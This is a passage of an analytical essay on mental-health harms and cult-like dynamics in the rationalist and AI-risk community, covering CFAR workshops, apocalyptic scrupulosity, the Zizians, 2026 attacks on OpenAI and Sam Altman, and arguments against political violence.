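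CFAR's *november 2025 workshop pilot program*, a short notice on its website, says that the first pilot "went quite well." Salamon reports that participants' favorite activity was taking turns helping each other with whatever they chose, and that similar exercises used to leave many people feeling hurried or attacked. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant in the second pilot, held near Austin in January 2026, says that it was fun and saved at least 20 hours of research work. The participant also cites a 2015 survey in which 135 people reported higher satisfaction with their work after a CFAR workshop, but a commenter pointed out that the survey had no control group. None of this tests Sabien's warning, which is about a small minority who might not show up among a few dozen satisfied participants. CFAR (2026) scheduled another workshop for the fall.

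### Apocalyptic scrupulosity

Brennan says many of the people who sat through endless debugging thought AI was the most important problem in the world and that their own depression, trauma or procrastination kept them from helping. Someone who believes that will try almost anything to fix themselves.

Scrupulosity is an old religious term for an obsessive fear of having sinned. Apocalyptic scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of being a bad person for not doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. It is easy to confuse with conscientiousness, but a conscientious person can finish a day's work and feel that it was enough. Evidence that AI is less dangerous than expected would comfort someone with an ordinary fear of catastrophe, but a scrupulous person wants reassurance that they are good, and the relief it brings soon wears off.

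LaSota seems to have had both the fear and the guilt. Salamon told Beam, for his *New York Times* article, that on long walks in 2016 LaSota agonized over whether her efforts against AI risk would help or backfire. LaSota also couldn't stop thinking about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted by the LessWrong user Roko, in which a future superintelligence tortures everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. The threat is supposed to frighten people today into building the machine.

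There are good reasons not to be frightened. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't change what they did earlier, so it would gain nothing unless it had some special reason to carry out the threat. It is also just as easy to imagine an AI that tortures the people who did help. LaSota feared something close to this second case. She wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. She also felt that she had to save it, which left her no acceptable choice. Mojave believes LaSota escaped the dread by becoming a threat herself, and cites LaSota's support for trials, after superintelligence arrives, to punish people for eating meat.

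Jessica Taylor, who worked on the problem professionally as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, felt similar guilt. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she describes a psychotic episode in 2017 during which she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world. She connected the episode with her surroundings, where people expected powerful AI soon and treated some ideas about it as too dangerous to discuss. She says that fear had kept her from writing much about these experiences until she saw how well readers received Curzi's account of Leverage.

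Few of those who replied called Taylor dishonest, but many disputed the cause. One person from MIRI thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Another, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, had had a very different experience and said that neither organization was uniform. Some blamed a circle around a former head of MIRI. The circle's members allegedly tried to free each other from society's influence with harsh conversations and psychedelic drugs. Others wanted Taylor to state plainly that Leverage had been much worse. Salamon was relieved that someone had raised the subject, and guessed that a four-day workshop often helps people but that living in workshop-like conditions for weeks or months does not. These explanations are compatible, and one person's history isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

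### The sleepless night

A little arithmetic can make the guilt seem reasonable. Suppose an extra night of work would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 8.

Going to bed then looks like letting eight people die for a night's rest, and the same calculation applies every night.

The argument's force comes entirely from the one-in-a-billion figure, which somebody made up because it sounded small. No experiment could distinguish it from one in a trillion, and at one in a trillion the night saves 0.008 lives.

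The sum also assumes that the work helps. Suppose it helps with probability *q* and otherwise does equal harm. The expected number of lives saved is 8*q* − 8(1 − *q*), or 8(2*q* − 1), which is zero when *q* is one half and negative below that. Harm is a real possibility in this field. Beam describes a feeling among rationalists that CFAR and MIRI had sped up AI by encouraging so many talented people to work on it. One commenter on CFAR's announcement said that a workshop ten years earlier had led them to study how to make AI more capable, which they now regret.

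Even if *q* is close to one, working through the night reduces later productivity. Say it yields six extra hours of work but makes the person 20% less productive over the next four eight-hour days. They lose 6.4 hours, more than they gained. These figures are also made up, but sleep loss does impair performance. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) kept 48 adults on different sleep schedules. After two weeks of six hours a night or less, people did as badly on some tests as others did after up to two nights without sleep, and they were largely unaware of how much worse they had become. Feeling fine is therefore poor evidence that someone should keep working.

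None of this proves that nobody should ever work late. It does mean that the sum can't show that sleep is selfish.

### Remedies

Brennan told Beam that the remedy is "strategic hypocrisy," which means saving for retirement and having children if you want them, even if you think the world will end in five years, because living as though it will end drives people insane. The advice is easy to follow, and for most people it isn't hypocritical, since someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving will still need a pension if it does. It will help scrupulous people less, because they may also feel guilty about the hypocrisy.

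Brennan also wants rationalists to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people without one as if their lives were pointless. Most people lack the skills for such a job. Those who try anyway may collect rejections or move from one small grant to the next, and the unlucky ones end up in a group like Leverage. Knowing the odds would spare some of them years of this. But hearing only the odds could make things worse for a person who already feels useless, so changing how the community treats people without these jobs probably matters more. That is also harder, because a community that thinks AI may kill everyone will admire the people trying to prevent it.

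In her 2022 essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon argues that neglecting sleep, friends and exercise makes sense only if the emergency is short and one knows how to deal with it. Skipping sleep may help with a problem that has to be solved in the next five hours, but not with one that will last a year. She thought the period of greatest risk from AI might be a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody had a good understanding of how to make AI safe. She therefore considered general abilities, such as scientific knowledge, honesty and practice at working in groups, the best preparation, and thought that people who burn themselves out on some random machine-learning internship lose more than they gain.

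This remedy is the most useful for someone who finds the arithmetic convincing, because it accepts that consequences matter and still gives them a reason to sleep. Its weakness is that it defends rest as useful, so a scrupulous reader can turn hobbies and friendships into more duties to fail at. The case for a normal life also gets weaker if the danger comes closer or people learn what to do about it. Salamon also tells people not to put off love and children for the sake of AI, but she calls this the hardest of her opinions to justify.

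In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explained how he copes with believing that the world is probably ending. He considers the man driven mad by approaching doom a cliché and refuses to become one. He reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. He also decides to stay sane, meaning that he doesn't let himself expect to break down. He suspects that almost no one else can copy this.

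Yudkowsky's reminder that it isn't about him addresses the problem most directly, because scrupulosity makes people treat a danger to everyone as a question about their own goodness. His example is someone who thought they were about to build a superhuman AI and, after meeting him, agonized over having almost destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near building one, but what annoyed Yudkowsky was that they had found a new way to make the story about themselves. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the post, said this sort of advice had helped him be less melodramatic.

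Yudkowsky's advice could backfire for people with obsessive guilt. He calls sanity "a skill issue," and though he insists that this is meant to give hope, they may hear that they have failed at one more thing. Another commenter objected that when the world is changing beyond recognition, people may not know what a sane response would be. Yudkowsky answered that staying still and dying quietly is a better plan than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better one should use it. He makes an exception for illness, where he says medication may work better than clearer thinking, and obsessive guilt is often an illness. Clinicians generally treat scrupulosity as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, for which there is medication and a well-tested talking therapy, whereas nobody has tested any of the rationalists' own remedies.

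## Does AI-doom framing feed cult-like dynamics?

Apocalyptic scrupulosity mostly hurts the person who has it. Critics of AI-doom framing, which presents AI as something that will either save everyone or kill everyone, think it also helps to produce cults and even killers. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. The framing makes the stakes total.
2. When the stakes are total, extreme demands and extreme acts seem justified.
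3. This happened with the Zizians.
4. So rationalists should change how they talk about AI, or what they believe about it.

Hardly anyone defends all four. Salamon told Beam that the all-or-nothing picture is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics," but she was describing a tendency and didn't blame it for the killings. Byron (2025) goes furthest, in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us—or Kill Us*, published in The Nation. She writes that the Zizians cited anarchism, libertarianism and veganism at different times to justify themselves, while their fear of AI stayed constant, and that they are the only people alleged to have murdered anyone because of such fears. No reported charge alleges that motive. Byron also finds LaSota's plan for making AI turn out well "muddled at best."

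The journalist Max Read gives doom framing a smaller role in cult-like dynamics. In his newsletter in early 2025, he noted that LessWrong describes the people who would like it there as curious, keen to improve themselves, willing to change their minds and unafraid of weird conclusions. He thinks each trait is good on its own, but that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants company and can be argued into anything. People who can dismiss an argument because it sounds nuts are safer. If Read is right, most of the problem would remain even if rationalists stopped talking about doom.

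Two other critics focus more on the framing than on the Zizians. Sigal Samuel of Vox, in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom at 99.5%, and that his co-author Nate Soares objects even to the word "risk" because it sounds too uncertain. She found it hard to hold in mind both their view and the rival view that AI is a normal technology. She concluded that each is a whole worldview, in which a faulty assumption is hard to spot because the other parts support it.

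*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, compares AI doom with religious prophecy. Both have a fallen world, a warning, a time of troubles, a threat to all humanity, a rescue and a paradise, and in the AI story the researcher is the rescuer. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow, since an accurate warning about an asteroid could have the same plot. Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, but any such list will contain only failed predictions, because nobody would survive a correct one to compile it.

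The all-or-nothing description fits Yudkowsky and Soares well, but it is a worse fit for people who put the danger at 10%. It also isn't unique to rationalists. The heads of AI companies have long talked about their own product in existential terms, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) describes a researcher who quit Anthropic over fears of runaway AI and a colleague who agreed with him but stayed.

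### Do total stakes make extreme acts seem justified?

Several people Brennan interviewed thought so. They blamed consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. If the good is large enough, any harm done to achieve it looks small. Dill's followers reasoned this way when they gave up so much to cure his depression. One interviewee said that "'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot."

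Another, who knew the Zizians, thought they were attracted to a story in which they mattered and had permission to do strange things. The story also ruined their sense of proportion. If every act affects the fate of the world, a quarrel about the dishes becomes enormous, and a gunfight with the police may seem no more serious. Salamon had a similar impression, telling Beam that LaSota's friends came to the Bay Area hoping to be main characters, found that they weren't, and decided to be anyway.

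However, most people who believe in total stakes do nothing of the kind. The Benton House resident who got out of bed for the sake of the universe now gives money to AI safety and global health. Brennan points out that saving the world in practice involves paperwork and small changes to code, and that people can go on feeling like heroes only if their project is vague. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky draws a comparison with 1945, when many people expected that nuclear weapons would spread and that their families would burn. They worked on treaties instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines.

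A threat to humanity's survival doesn't by itself justify extreme acts, even on consequentialist grounds. The justification depends on whether the act would help, and if it backfires, higher stakes make the harm worse. But someone who is frightened and wants to matter may think only about the stakes.

### Ideas, revenge or mental illness?

Academics who study abusive groups often say that isolation, lost sleep and manipulation matter more than the group's beliefs. Brennan's interviewees mostly disagreed, and Brennan says outright that the Zizians attacked Lind and shot at the police because they believed in a decision theory that required them always to escalate when threatened. They had argued for it seriously long before anyone was hurt. The man accused of killing Lind apparently knew LaSota mainly through her blog, so daily pressure from a leader can hardly explain what he allegedly did.

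Beam's reading was revenge and mental illness. Taylor told him that she couldn't see how stabbing a landlord would help anyone build safe AI.

These explanations are compatible. Someone who is mentally ill may see threats everywhere, and a rule of always retaliating gives that person a principle for taking revenge. LaSota's blog gives some support to Brennan's explanation. She described a fight with a housemate in which she felt obliged not to let him gain from aggression, and considered coming back at night to ruin his car's engine. But people also find principles to justify grudges they already have, and since the defendants deny the charges, they haven't explained their motives in court.

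Whoever is right, the rule about escalation doesn't depend on beliefs about AI. LaSota could have applied it to rent or meat without ever worrying about superintelligence. Fear of AI brought her to the Bay Area and probably added to her sense of importance, so it may have contributed indirectly, but that is a much weaker claim than Byron's.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, told Beam that LaSota was simply a dangerous person who had latched on to rationalism. He guessed there was about a 55% chance that she would otherwise be leading a different cult. He meant this as a defense, but it leaves about a 45% chance that without rationalism she would not have led a cult, and a different cult might not have been linked to any deaths. His guess also covers only LaSota, and some of her associates might never have joined any group if they hadn't met this one.

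### "Never back down"

The theory is timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky designed for cases in which other people or machines can predict what you will do. You choose as though you were deciding how everyone who reasons like you will behave, and also what others predict you will do, whereas under the more common causal theory you choose the act that will have the best effects from now on.

Blackmail illustrates the difference. If a blackmailer demands $100 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost you $1,000, paying is cheaper once you have received the demand. But a blackmailer who can foresee that you won't pay has nothing to gain from threatening you, so people who never pay may do better overall. LaSota took the theory to mean that one should never back down from a confrontation, even when fighting makes things worse, because a person known for this won't have to fight.

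A policy of never backing down deters only people who predict your response before deciding whether to threaten you. The agents who stopped the car in Vermont were acting on a database entry about a visa. A sheriff who carries out an eviction is following a court order, and will come back with more deputies if the tenants resist. In effect, the state also has a policy of never backing down, and it is far better armed.

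We can work out how much deterrence the policy would need. Let *c* be the cost of yielding, *F* the cost of fighting, and *p* the share of opponents who would stay away from someone who never yields. Someone who always yields pays *c* per confrontation. Someone who never yields pays (1 − *p*)*F* on average, which is less only if

*p* > 1 − *c*/*F*.

If a fight is a hundred times as bad as giving in, a policy of always fighting has to deter more than 99% of opponents to do better than giving in. The ratio is surely even higher for a tenant choosing between moving a box truck and risking death or life in prison, and a policy can't deter people who haven't heard of it. Yudkowsky's theory also takes these harms into account, so it implies that the tenant should move the truck.

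### Are rationalist groups worse than others?

One of Brennan's interviewees thought that AI-doom framing doesn't feed cult-like dynamics. The interviewee argued that abuse, bad workplaces and even murder happen everywhere, and that people write more about the cases with an elaborate philosophical justification. Nobody has the figures to check this. A researcher would have to define "dysfunctional group" in advance, search for such groups equally hard everywhere, and count the people who could have joined one. The comparison group should be people who don't expect doom but are also young, short of money and far from family, as many rationalists in troubled groups were. Comparing rationalists who expect doom with rationalists who don't would be even better.

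LaSota's associates have allegedly killed four people, but no one can estimate the community's homicide rate from these deaths, because they all involve one small circle and are really a single case. Any estimate would also depend heavily on the community's size. If it had 10,000 members over ten years, four killings would be 4 per 100,000 people a year, a little below the recent American homicide rate of roughly 5 to 7. If it had 2,000 members, the figure would be 20, about three or four times the national rate. The national rate is also too high a benchmark, because well-educated programmers should be far less violent than average.

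### Harmful beliefs and false beliefs

Even if critics are right that expecting doom makes some people dangerous, it doesn't follow that the expectation is wrong. Yudkowsky mocks this inference in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he imagines the laws of physics checking that no true fact could ever be used to argue for violence. Whether superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how such systems would behave and what people could do about it, and informed people disagree about both.

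If belief in AI doom spreads partly because it makes believers feel important, the number of people who hold it is weaker evidence that it is true, but their arguments still need to be answered.

The evidence about harm bears much more directly on how people talk about AI risk than on what they believe, just as a doctor has reason to break bad news carefully. Rationalists can give reasons for their probabilities, admit that well-informed people disagree, and tell newcomers that no single person will decide the outcome. They can do this without hiding their beliefs, but it won't satisfy critics who object to the beliefs themselves. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks the risk is far higher than 10% and can't honestly tell people otherwise.

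### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the argument had shifted from the Zizians to people who threatened AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place, after callers warned the police that a 27-year-old man was threatening to murder people at its offices. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) identifies him as a cofounder of Stop AI, a small group that uses civil disobedience. He had allegedly assaulted another of its leaders in an internal dispute. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece that relays The Atlantic's reporting, says he declared that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me." He disappeared without attacking the offices and was still missing the next spring. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025.

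On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto advocating killing AI executives and investors, and that the man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19.

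Both activist groups that the press linked to him deny any involvement. PauseAI campaigns by legal means for a halt to the most advanced AI. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and never attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes and stopped posting. These are the groups' own accounts, but nobody has produced evidence that contradicts them.

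Unlike the firebombing and the threat against OpenAI's offices, other incidents that spring have no visible connection to campaigning about AI risk. Muir's *Why is everyone trying to kill Sam Altman?* recounts that two days after the firebombing, a man and a woman fired at Altman's house from a car. Their motive is unclear. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes shots fired into the home of an Indianapolis council member in a dispute over a local data center the member had backed. On April 15, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby to warn that someone was going to kill an executive there, and left without violence or an arrest.

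Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious people even if it never calls for violence. The firebombing supports her claim better than the Zizian killings do, because the target and the alleged manifesto were both connected to AI. If the suspect was psychotic, the rhetoric may not have made him violent, but it could still have influenced whom he chose to attack.

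There are rival explanations. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, traces the danger to how AI is disrupting jobs and institutions. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) blame enthusiasts who describe AI as inevitable, which leaves opponents feeling desperate. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy machines. He noted that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

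AI-risk organizations condemned the firebombing at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which is PauseAI's largest funder, said violence had no place in the debate, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). PauseAI argues that organized protest makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something peaceful to do. This is plausible but untested, and the suspect spent two years on PauseAI's server without joining any of its campaigns.

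### Ethical injunctions

Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about ethical injunctions, which are rules against acts such as murder that hold even when someone has a very good argument for breaking them. Yudkowsky, who proposed the idea in 2008, reasoned that human minds evolved to find selfish and violent acts justified, so a person's feeling that a particular killing is an exception is poor evidence that it is one.

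Suppose that in a population of a million, one person is correctly convinced that they could prevent a catastrophe by committing a murder, and a hundred others are wrongly convinced of the same thing. On these invented numbers, a convinced person has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Feeling certain doesn't improve those odds, because all 101 people feel certain.

Brennan adds that people should trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that they should hurt someone or that nothing else matters. If an argument has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. Skeptics can apply the same test to arguments for AI doom, though believers would answer that their conclusion doesn't depend on one long chain.

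An injunction works only for people who accept it. LaSota told her readers to reject morality, by which she seems to have meant conventional morality. A community norm would therefore hardly have restrained her, but it might have made some of those readers warier of her.

### LessWrong's arguments about violence

Rationalists have argued openly about whether their beliefs imply violence against AI labs. In one LessWrong exchange, a user argued on expected-value grounds that anyone who thinks extinction is very likely should see any action that slows AI as worthwhile. Others replied that people are bad at predicting what happens when they break a basic rule, and cited environmentalists who made climate change worse by fighting nuclear power.

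In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replies that violence wouldn't work. Other people would replace a dead researcher or a ruined company, and the company's chips would go to a competitor. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of humanity. He compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. He thinks only an international ban could help, and that governments would have to enforce it, if necessary by an airstrike on an illegal data center. He considers this fundamentally different from private violence because people can know the law in advance and avoid the penalty. He also complains that opponents misquote him as wanting to bomb data centers.

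One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* found the puppy analogy unconvincing because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an attacker thinks that Altman is helping to cause the AI race and that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky's case rests on facts about the industry, so a reader can reject it by disputing those facts or by deciding that even a short delay is worth a life. An injunction against violence doesn't depend on either judgment. Mowshowitz stated one in the title of his own post after the attacks, *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

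The dispute over moderation escalated on May 25, 2026, when Mikhail Samin, who had clashed with Habryka before, posted a request to discuss LessWrong's policy of allowing calls for violence. A user who said he had always been violent had posted a comment that a friend of Samin's reported to the FBI. Samin wanted to allow general debate about when violence is justified but ban specific calls for it. He feared that would-be attackers, whom nobody on the site would dissuade, might find each other there.

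Habryka replied that he would probably remove direct attempts to organize an attack, and that he had already disabled the user's private messages. He allows people to advocate violence in general terms because they then meet counterarguments and many downvotes. jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, worried that visible censorship would make people think others secretly sympathized. Samin answered that silence proves little either way, since sympathizers have good reasons to keep quiet. He added that LessWrong limits how often unpopular users can post, which cuts short the arguments meant to change their minds. Samin's post ended with a score of −5.

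The man accused of attacking Altman's house is the nearest thing to a test case. Stop AI's strict rule kept talk of violence off its forum, but after he left, nobody there could argue with him or notice that he was getting worse. PauseAI let him stay and warned him once. If the charges are true, neither approach stopped him.
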